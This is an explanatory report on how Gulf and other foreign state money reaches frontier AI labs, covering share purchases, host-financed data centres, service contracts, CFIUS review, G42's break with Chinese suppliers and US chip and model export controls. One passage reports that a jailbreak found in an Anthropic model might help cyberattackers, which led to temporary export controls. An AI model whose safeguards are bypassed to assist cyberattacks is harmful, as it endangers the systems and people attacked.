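# Foreign government deals and Gulf investment as funding for frontier AI labs

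## How money from foreign states reaches a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Two of the best known, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American. Since 2023 these labs have turned to foreign governments for capital, data centres, customers and political support. Many of the governments with large sums to invest are in the Persian Gulf, where oil and gas exports have filled state investment funds for decades.

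News reports tend to put one dollar figure on a foreign state's deal with a frontier lab, but that figure can cover arrangements with very different effects on the lab's finances. It can refer to shares a state fund has bought, a building a state company will put up, software a ministry will use, or a signed statement of intent with no money committed yet.

### Why labs seek such sums

Training and running large models takes compute, meaning specialised chips, data centres and electricity. OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on compute by the end of 2030, more than the $840 billion in revenue it forecasts over the same years, according to a company presentation seen by the Financial Times and relayed in CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. It expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. The $122 billion it raised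 in March 2026 covers less than half of that gap, and OpenAI is on track to exhaust it by 2028. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

Anthropic is in a more comfortable position, at least for now, because it can pay the next year's bills without money from foreign states. Its long-term contracts to buy or lease, almost all of them for computing capacity, total about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its stock-market listing in November raised another $107.3 billion, including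 a $26 billion private placement with technology companies. Later payments will be harder to cover. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a slightly higher total of $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030, while Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion.

Few investors can put several billion dollars into one company at once. Public markets can supply that much money. Anthropic's public offering alone was a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But OpenAI has postponed its listing until at least 2027. Until then it has to find private buyers, and those able to invest billions are mostly technology companies, large asset managers and state funds.

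### The states and their funds

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. It usually invests surplus export earnings or reserves, and it can wait a long time for a return.

Abu Dhabi has most of the oil in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates. Its sovereign wealth fund, Mubadala, invests across many industries. Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud group, back MGX, a firm set up to invest in AI. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42, the country's main AI company, and chairs MGX, its main AI investor. The Decoder notes that he is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

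MGX invests money from foreign investors alongside Emirati money. It closed a $49 billion fund in 2026 with investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*, and plans to spend around $10 billion a year. "State-backed" is thus a better description than "sovereign wealth fund", the label The Decoder uses. MGX invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. NDTV reports that it co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February and OpenAI's round in March, but The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation* names SoftBank and Andreessen Horowitz as the leaders of the OpenAI round and lists MGX among the other participants.

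Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), backs Humain, a state-owned AI company that plans data centres with a combined 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Humain also buys shares, and in February 2026 it put $3 billion into xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

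Qatar is among the largest exporters of liquefied natural gas and invests part of the proceeds through the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA).

Singapore, though outside the Gulf, also invests state wealth in AI companies. GIC manages much of the government's foreign reserves. Temasek, a separate state-owned investment company, joined OpenAI's March funding round.

### Four channels

**Shares.** In the simplest arrangement, a state's fund buys newly issued shares. The lab receives cash that it never has to repay and can spend as it likes. The state receives part of the company, with whatever votes and access to information the shares carry. Talks about such a purchase don't reliably show how much money will arrive. In October 2026 Emirati funds discussed putting as much as $10 billion into OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock*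 (2026). By 6 November investors had together wired roughly $11 billion to OpenAI as the initial part of the round, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reported that MGX took part, but neither of these November reports gives the Emirati share.

A state, or a company close to it, can pay for a data centre that a lab then uses. Under the announced plan for Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, G42 funds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle, an American cloud company, operate it. The lab gains capacity without raising the construction money, while the host state gains a site on its own territory and a step towards sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that it can run under its own law even if the models come from a foreign company. The US government must also approve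 the export of American chips to such a site.

Labs seldom get data-centre capacity for free. Lenders want to know who will use a data centre before they finance it, so builders look for an offtaker, a customer that commits in advance to buy the capacity. A lab that becomes the offtaker takes on years of payments. Money can also flow back to the United States. The UAE agreed to help build equivalent infrastructure there, and MGX is an investor in Stargate, the US data-centre venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025.

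**Contracts for models and services.** Ministries and state companies pay labs for AI models and services, much as private firms do. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI signed deals with the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC), Mubadala and a UAE government department, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*. ADNOC wants software agents that forecast oil supply, demand and prices, and Mubadala wants help with investment analysis. The report gives no contract prices. OpenAI was seeking billions from Emirati state-backed investors at the time, and Mubadala is on both the buying and investing sides, as a customer of OpenAI and a backer of MGX. These ties make the contracts weaker evidence of demand than sales to unconnected buyers.

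Private backers often have overlapping roles too. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

A **memorandum of understanding** is a signed statement of what a company and a government intend to do together. It often names no price, and signing it requires no payment. Its wording determines what is legally binding, whatever its title. Many memoranda state that they create no legal obligations, or make only a few clauses binding, typically those on confidentiality and on who bears which costs. Most courts would find a promise to "explore" or "collaborate" too vague to enforce. Either side can usually withdraw with little harm except to its reputation. The lab gets access to ministers and a public endorsement, while the government gets a public commitment from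 a well-known company and perhaps priority over others. Money changes hands only if the parties later sign a contract that sets a price.

A single partnership can combine several of these. When OpenAI (2025) introduced OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments, it offered help with data centres inside the partner country and a version of ChatGPT for its citizens. It also proposed a national start-up fund with local and OpenAI money, and said partner countries would invest in the wider Stargate project. The state may therefore be a builder, a customer and an investor at once, and part of OpenAI's own money would go to the partner country. A headline total for such a partnership means very little unless it is broken down into these parts.

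### Revenue, capital and avoided spending

Only the service contract produces revenue, the money a company earns by selling something. Cash from new shares is capital. It can pay the same bills, but it doesn't show whether the business can support itself, and issuing the shares leaves existing owners with a smaller fraction of the company. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in capital by the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, several times all the revenue it had ever earned.

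A host-financed site reduces the spending a lab has to finance, but it provides neither revenue nor capital. The size of the benefit depends on what the lab would have done otherwise. If it would have built the site itself, it avoids the whole construction bill. If it would have rented capacity from Microsoft or Google, it still pays rent and gains only from any lower prices or earlier delivery the host offers.

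Suppose a Gulf state has $5 billion for a lab worth $1 trillion, including any new money.

- As shares, the $5 billion buys the state's fund 0.5% of the company.
- As a host-financed site, the $5 billion goes to builders and chip makers. The lab agrees to pay $1.4 billion a year for the capacity over five years.
- As a service contract, a ministry pays the lab $1 billion a year for five years. Serving the ministry costs the lab $600 million a year.

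| Hypothetical $5 billion as | Lab's cash | Ownership | Future obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $5 billion at once | Fund holds 0.5% | No repayment |
| Host-financed site | Nothing at signing; $5 billion of construction spending avoided if the lab would have built the site | Unchanged | $7 billion in fees over five years |
| Service contract | $1 billion a year, of which $400 million remains after serving costs | Unchanged | Five years of service, at a cost of $3 billion |

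Selling the shares gives the lab $5 billion to spend as it chooses. The contract leaves it with $2 billion, spread over five years, before it pays for research and other overheads. The site provides no cash, and the lab may still owe the fees if demand for its models falls. A non-binding memorandum for the same $5 billion would not change any figure in the table.

### What CFIUS reviews

The US government's Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. It can review any transaction that could give a foreign investor control of such a business. Since a 2018 law, it can also review certain smaller investments that are not passive (Latham & Watkins, *CFIUS Booklet Key Questions Answered 2025*, 2025).

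Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the main assets, entering major contracts or dismissing senior managers, and it does not depend only on the size of the stake. In the examples in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, an investor with 9% of the shares and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives has control, while an investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only standard minority protections does not.

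CFIUS can review even a small foreign stake that doesn't give the investor control, if the business deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, a class that plausibly includes a frontier lab. Under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, the investor must also gain access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in decisions about the technology or data. A purely passive purchase of 7% on the open market falls outside the rule, according to an official example that CustomsMobile reproduces. The reasoning is that the security risk comes from what an investor can learn or decide, and a holder with no votes and no special access can learn or decide little.

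eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires an investor in which a foreign government has a substantial interest to file in advance when acquiring a substantial interest in one of these sensitive businesses. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the threshold for the investor's stake at 25% of the votes, which would cost about $250 billion in a company worth $1 trillion with one vote per share. A separate filing duty can apply to much smaller stakes if they carry the rights just described and the business has critical technology that would need an American licence for export to the investor. CFIUS lists Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but no Gulf state, as states whose investors may qualify for exemptions.

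Anthropic's share structure makes it even harder for an investor to gain control. Its founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that some of Google's and Amazon's stock is non-voting. A state fund that buys ordinary shares on the market gets a financial interest but very little formal power.

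CFIUS has no comparable role in the other channels, because a data centre in Abu Dhabi or a contract with an Emirati ministry is not ordinarily an investment in an American business. The US government's main means of control there is the export licence for the chips. A review of formal rights is also a poor guide to an investor's bargaining power. A fund with no vote can still decline to join the next round, and a lab that expects to need its money has reason to take that into account.

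## G42, Microsoft and the conditions set by Washington

The US government's leverage over G42 came from export licences for chips. In 2023, American officials saw the Abu Dhabi group as a possible route for American technology to reach China. G42 then gave up Chinese suppliers, took on Microsoft as a shareholder and accepted security terms that the two companies had drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments. By July 2026, G42 could buy Nvidia's most advanced AI chips without a licence.

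### Chinese suppliers and American suspicions

OpenAI first partnered with G42 in October 2023, according to Asia Times. The next month, the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies were investigating G42's work with Chinese companies. Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions, had provided G42's technology infrastructure, and the CIA had issued a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, according to a summary in Fortune (2023). The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner* reports that Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoun during the sheikh's visit.

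G42 responded within days, announcing in December that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers and buy American equipment. "We cannot work with both sides," Peng told the Financial Times, in remarks reported by Fortune (2023).

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods to foreign organisations on the list. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) cited G42's relationships with Huawei and with BGI, a Chinese genomics company, and named Microsoft and OpenAI among the American companies whose dealings with G42 exposed them to theft of their technology. G42 denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its military industry.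 By mid-February it had sold Chinese investments, and Gallagher welcomed the reduction, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

How completely G42 broke with China is less clear. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report, treats the transfer as an attempt to obscure G42's ties to Beijing, and repeats an allegation that G42 had supplied technology used to improve Chinese missiles. Moving the fund to Lunate takes it off G42's books but doesn't establish that the people behind G42 gave up their interest in it.

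The CIA also sent Jonny Gannon, a veteran officer, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether G42 could be trusted with American technology, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed by The Jerusalem Post. Gannon examined the company's leadership, partners and security practices. Over time, Emirati officials learned through him what changes Washington wanted. G42 then replaced Chinese technology, reduced its exposure to China and accepted further security and compliance requirements.

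### Microsoft's stake and the assurances

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. The money went from an American company to an Emirati one, the reverse of MGX's purchases of shares in the labs. Microsoft also gained a large customer, because G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies would also support a $1 billion fund for developers (Microsoft, 2024).

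The White House presented the investment as a way to push Huawei out of G42, according to Fortune (2024). The security terms are in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the parties are Microsoft and G42, which consulted the American and Emirati governments while drafting it. The agreement binds both companies to meet or exceed American standards in several areas:

- cybersecurity and the physical security of sites
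- export controls and the transfer of technology
- data protection and responsible use of AI
- checks on who the customers are.

In November 2025, Microsoft said that it had consulted members of Congress from both parties and that the companies had based their compliance system on industry practice and auditing standards.

Neither of Microsoft's accounts names an outside auditor or a penalty for a breach. Microsoft also helps vouch for G42's conduct while having a financial interest in the company as its shareholder and cloud supplier. The agreement does give Washington an American director inside G42 and written duties to cite, neither of which it had in 2023. Supporters of closer cooperation also argued that shutting the UAE out of American technology would drive it towards Beijing.

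In November 2025 Microsoft put its total investment in the UAE from 2023 to the end of 2029 at $15.2 billion, more than half of which it had yet to spend.

| Microsoft in the UAE | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 to 2029, planned |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in G42 | $1.5 billion | None listed |
| Data centres and other capital spending | More than $4.6 billion | More than $5.5 billion |
| Local operating expenses and cost of goods sold | More than $1.2 billion | Almost $2.4 billion |
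| Total | Just over $7.3 billion | More than $7.9 billion |

Smith's post states that Microsoft is spending this money in the UAE and did not raise it there. Frontier labs still benefit, because Microsoft uses its Emirati data centres to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab can therefore sell in the UAE through Microsoft without building a site or obtaining chips there itself.

### Chip rules from Biden to Trump

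The US Commerce Department decides which advanced chips exporters may send abroad, and to whom. Until July 2026, it kept the UAE in a group of countries that faced extra restrictions because of concerns about missile technology. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to those countries, and getting one could take months.

Microsoft was one of the few companies to obtain such licences under President Biden. They allowed it to build up a mix of Nvidia chips in the UAE with the combined computing power of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia model.

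In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The first could receive unlimited chips, the second faced caps, and the third, the countries of concern, could receive none. The UAE was in the second tier. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with it. This removed the coming cap, but Emirati buyers still needed licences.

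That same week the two governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI. Reuters reported preliminary terms that would allow the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, 100,000 of them for G42. The plan also included a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which Stargate UAE would later join, and the UAE would help build matching data centres in the United States. Three weeks after the announcement, Reuters' sources still considered the deal far from final.

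The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official text of a later rule, values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* describes a sum of that size as a pledge, so the figure may include money not yet invested.

The licences actually granted covered fewer chips. In September 2025, Commerce approved more licences for Microsoft, covering Nvidia GB300 chips equivalent to 60,400 of the older A100s. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Deepens UAE AI Push with $15B Investment* gives the figure as 60,400 GB300s, a large overstatement because one GB300 is equivalent to several A100s. Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) contrasts the licences with President Trump's recent statement that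 Nvidia's top chips would not leave the United States.

G42 received its own approval on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. According to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which officials were still discussing with the companies when they announced the approvals.

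| Licences for the UAE | Microsoft, under Biden | Microsoft, September 2025 | G42, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Conditions | Cybersecurity and national security terms | Updated safeguards | Security and reporting requirements |
| Delivery | In the country by November 2025 | Smith expected the chips within months | G42 expected its first chips within months in January 2026 |

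The last entry comes from ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). If the reported plan counted similar chips, G42's approval was for about a third of one year's allocation. Only the first column describes equipment that its owner says is in place.

### Licence-free access in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the country group with the most favourable treatment. UAE government agencies, two Emirati companies and a list of American companies can now receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. The Emirati companies are G42 and its subsidiary Core42, according to the law firm Steptoe. The American ones include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), which does not name Anthropic among them.

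The change removes one source of delay for OpenAI at any Emirati site it uses. But Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out that the exemption is narrower than some of the press coverage suggested. A licence is still required unless the final recipient of the chips and every end user are on the approved list. State-owned companies don't count as government agencies, so ADNOC and Mubadala would need approvals of their own. MGX received only a promise that Commerce would look favourably on licence applications involving it. Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply to everyone.

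G42's exemption is also temporary. To keep their status, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company, with American investors owning most of it, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. In 2023 Washington's condition for cooperation was a change of suppliers, but by 2026 its conditions included a change of ownership and nationality for the UAE's main AI company.

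Officials gave military reasons for the new status. The UAE had fought alongside the United States in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, carrying out dozens of airstrikes and intercepting hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials approached the White House after the war began, and an American official told the Journal that the UAE's conduct had shown it to be a reliable ally. No other Middle Eastern state receives the same treatment, and Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only country in its new group that is not a member of the multilateral export-control regimes.

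Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that help against Iran doesn't prove that a country can keep a data centre secure. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the change also ends debate within the administration over exports to companies like G42, which had been contentious partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers. Under a licensing system, officials can refuse a shipment or attach conditions to it, but the exemption removes that opportunity for approved buyers. The public also loses the licence announcements, which gave some idea of how many chips were going to the UAE.

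### The World Liberty investment

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. The Wall Street Journal revealed the stake a year later. Trump's financial disclosures show $263 million from the sale.

Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board, according to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use its stablecoin, a token meant to hold the value of one dollar, for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. A stablecoin's issuer can earn interest on the money behind it. Bloomberg estimated that a 4% yield on the tokens Binance still held that July would bring in $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family.

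The Senate Democrats list ten decisions since then that benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals, CFIUS's clearance of G42's investment in the American chip company Cerebras, and a faster CFIUS process for some foreign investors. The staff report raises the "possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a House Democrat, used similarly guarded language at a hearing in July 2026.

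The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump family members or World Liberty executives. His denial does not cover other officials' conversations. He called the new policy one of the administration's most significant achievements.

The payments are well documented and create an obvious conflict of interest. But none of these accounts documents an agreement to trade chips for investment, and the timing alone can't establish one. The UAE began pushing for chips under Biden, whose administration had already licensed Microsoft's exports, and the war gave Washington a separate reason to reward the UAE in 2026. The connection is still a commercial risk for a lab, because chip access that opponents regard as bought is an easy target for the next Congress or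 president.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The chip rules govern hardware. In June 2026 Commerce applied export controls to the models themselves, and these did reach foreign customers.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign citizens on its own staff and elsewhere in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

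Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans. Its less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026).

The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon, which owns shares in Anthropic, had found one in Fable 5 that might help cyberattackers, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that the same standard would stop nearly every frontier model release if applied to all developers. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem, in comments to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's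 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Washington lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the organisations cleared to use the model as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). Foreign customers therefore lost access to both models for at least 18 days, and the partial exemption did little to help them.

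Commerce based the controls partly on its power to control emerging technologies, and partly on a rule against exports that could end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It also asserted that giving someone access to a model counts as an export, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes as novel. Under that interpretation, a lab that keeps its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on American servers can still need permission to let a foreign customer use the model.

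OpenAI came under similar pressure. In the same weeks, it agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The arrangement was nominally voluntary, but Commerce had just shown with the Anthropic export ban that it could restrict a lab the government no longer trusted.

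A lab's foreign sales therefore depend on two governments. The host state decides whether its ministries will buy and whether a site may operate. Washington decides which chips may go to that site and, if it repeats the June order, who may use the model. The two American permissions are separate, so an Emirati ministry could have a data centre full of approved chips and still lose access to a new model because its staff are foreign citizens. It could use an older model or one from another company, but sovereign AI that relies on a lab's newest model still depends on US permission.

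The host state's money does not remove that risk, and a long contract can make it more expensive. The July exemption for the UAE took effect the day Commerce released it, without a public comment period. A later administration could try to withdraw it just as quickly, and a lab that had committed to rent an Emirati site might still owe years of fees.

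## OpenAI for Countries: what is offered and on what terms

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025, six days before the Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule. The company promised to coordinate the programme with the US government, and according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, the two would work closely to decide where OpenAI's technology could go. A government that joins therefore needs Washington's consent as well as OpenAI's.

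### The five parts of the offer

OpenAI's announcement lists five parts and gives no prices. It does not describe how they affect OpenAI's finances, but this is mostly clear from what each part involves.

| Part of the offer | Partner gives | Partner gets | Effect on OpenAI's finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in the country | Some or all of the funding | Local capacity, with data kept at home | Less construction to finance, but possibly years of rent |
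| Localised ChatGPT | Payment, if the state buys access for citizens | ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture | Revenue |
| Security and safety controls | Nothing stated | Better protection for sites and models | Cost |
| National start-up fund | Local capital | Investment in local companies | Cost at first, with possible returns and new customers later |
| Investment in Stargate | Capital | Not stated | Capital for data centres, but no revenue |

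OpenAI would earn revenue directly only from the localised ChatGPT and any other models and services the government buys. The Financial Times opinion column *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’* describes foreign governments as a new revenue stream for OpenAI at a time when investors had grown wary of Stargate.

Governments can pick from the list. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that the deals would vary and that some places might want a model only for a specific purpose. McKay reports in *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure* that both OpenAI and the governments would put in money, with arrangements that depend on each country's needs.

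Critics have attacked the investment in Stargate more than any other term. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* says it requires every partner to put matching funds into American infrastructure. In its own text, OpenAI says it expects partner countries to invest in expanding Stargate worldwide, but it sets no amount and doesn't mention matching. Its announcements of later deals with Germany, India, Malta and Singapore give the stronger claim little support, since they mention no payment by those governments into Stargate.

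The start-up funds have also turned out smaller than the original offer suggested. In Italy and Greece, OpenAI gives start-ups technical mentoring and credits for using its models. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value and encourage the start-ups to build on its technology.

In August 2025 OpenAI added open-weight models to the programme (*Open weights and AI for all*, 2025). A government can download these models and run them on its own machines, and neither OpenAI nor Washington can then switch them off. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, and it earns nothing from a government's use of the open ones unless that government also buys services.

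### From data centres to adoption

In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to head the programme. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) described the job as working with governments on AI infrastructure. By late January the emphasis had moved to new schemes for education, health, AI skills, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-ups, which Osborne announced in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026). He uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and what people typically use them for.

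*Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the evidence for this gap. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Reasoning tokens are the units of text a model produces while it works through a question. The overhang therefore measures how heavily people use an OpenAI product, and closing it would mean more use of that product. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. The features may save time, but people whose jobs suit the tools are also likely to use them more.

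OpenAI (2026) launched the education scheme the same day with Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the UAE and an association of Italian universities. Singapore joined in May (OpenAI, 2026). Agreements like these need no building site or power supply, so OpenAI can sign them much faster than it can open data centres. They also bring in paying users sooner, if the free or subsidised periods lead to purchases.

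### Partnerships announced by December 2026

OpenAI's first target was ten projects with countries or regions. In January 2026 it claimed partnerships with eleven countries, and it has since added at least India, Malta, Singapore and Chile. OpenAI put the combined GDP of the countries it had reached by January at about $15.4 trillion, which does not measure the value of any deal. Lehane wrote that the programme had worked with more than 50 countries, according to Newswav's *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI*. That count presumably includes much looser contacts.

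For the first eleven countries, the money and status below are as OpenAI gave them by January 2026, unless a later date appears.

| Country | Announced | Type | Stated money | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | By January 2026 | Data centre | None | Planned |
| Australia | By January 2026 | Data centre, skills training | A$7 billion for a campus that NEXTDC, a local company, will develop | Planned |
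| Estonia | By January 2026 | Education scheme | None | ChatGPT Edu in every secondary school |
| Germany | September 2025 | Service for the public sector | None | Launch planned for 2026 |
| Greece | By January 2026 | Education scheme, start-up support | None | School pilots under way |
| Ireland | By January 2026 | Training for small businesses and founders | None | Announced |
| Italy | By January 2026 | Start-up support, skills training | None | Start-up support under way |
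| Norway | By January 2026 | Data centre | None | Announced, with no operating capacity stated |
| South Korea | By January 2026 | Data centre, joint research | None | Planned |
| UAE | By January 2026 | Data centre, education scheme, service agreements | None | One government pilot in use, November 2026 |
| United Kingdom | By January 2026 | Data centre | None | Announced |
| India | February 2026 | Data centre, business software | None | First 100 megawatts planned |
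| Malta | May 2026 | Service contract | Undisclosed | About 32,000 people have finished the required course |
| Singapore | May 2026 | AI lab, education scheme | More than S$300 million | More than 200 jobs planned over several years |
| Chile | November 2026 | Memorandum | None | Signed, non-binding |

By its own count, OpenAI passed its target in under nine months. But it set the target in an announcement about infrastructure, and only seven of these fifteen partnerships include a new data centre. Germany could count as an eighth, because a local company there is expanding an existing cloud.

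The two published sums are not payments to OpenAI. NEXTDC will develop the Australian campus. OpenAI (2026) does not name the payer of the S$300 million in Singapore, but it quotes an official who welcomes OpenAI's expansion there as an investment, so the money probably comes mostly from OpenAI.

OpenAI's main partner in India is Tata, a private conglomerate, and the announcement mentions no spending by the Indian government. OpenAI will be the first paying customer of Tata's data-centre business, beginning with 100 megawatts and possibly growing to one gigawatt (OpenAI, 2026). Tata plans to give hundreds of thousands of its employees ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies. Without the price of either contract, it is impossible to tell which company will pay more.

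Malta is the clearest example of OpenAI selling to a state. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 16 May, citizens who complete a University of Malta course on AI receive ChatGPT Plus free for a year. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* reports that the deputy prime minister, Ian Borg, flew to Silicon Valley to sign the contract. The price is secret, and Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that the government refused to publish the agreement because it contains commercially sensitive information, though the economy minister said that an opposition MP could see it in confidence.

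The Next Web (2026) calculated a retail value of roughly $130 million if every resident took part, but far fewer have. The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (2026) gives the number who had started the course after seven weeks, and Illum reports that about 32,000 people have now finished it. At $240 a year each, 32,000 subscriptions would retail for about $7.7 million. A government buying in bulk would normally pay less, and even the full price would be less than 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The €100 million that Malta set aside in its 2026 budget is for digital and AI adoption generally, so it doesn't show the price either.

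At the other extreme, Chile's science ministry signed a memorandum on training civil servants and helping start-ups. The deal is non-binding and specifies no investment, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026).

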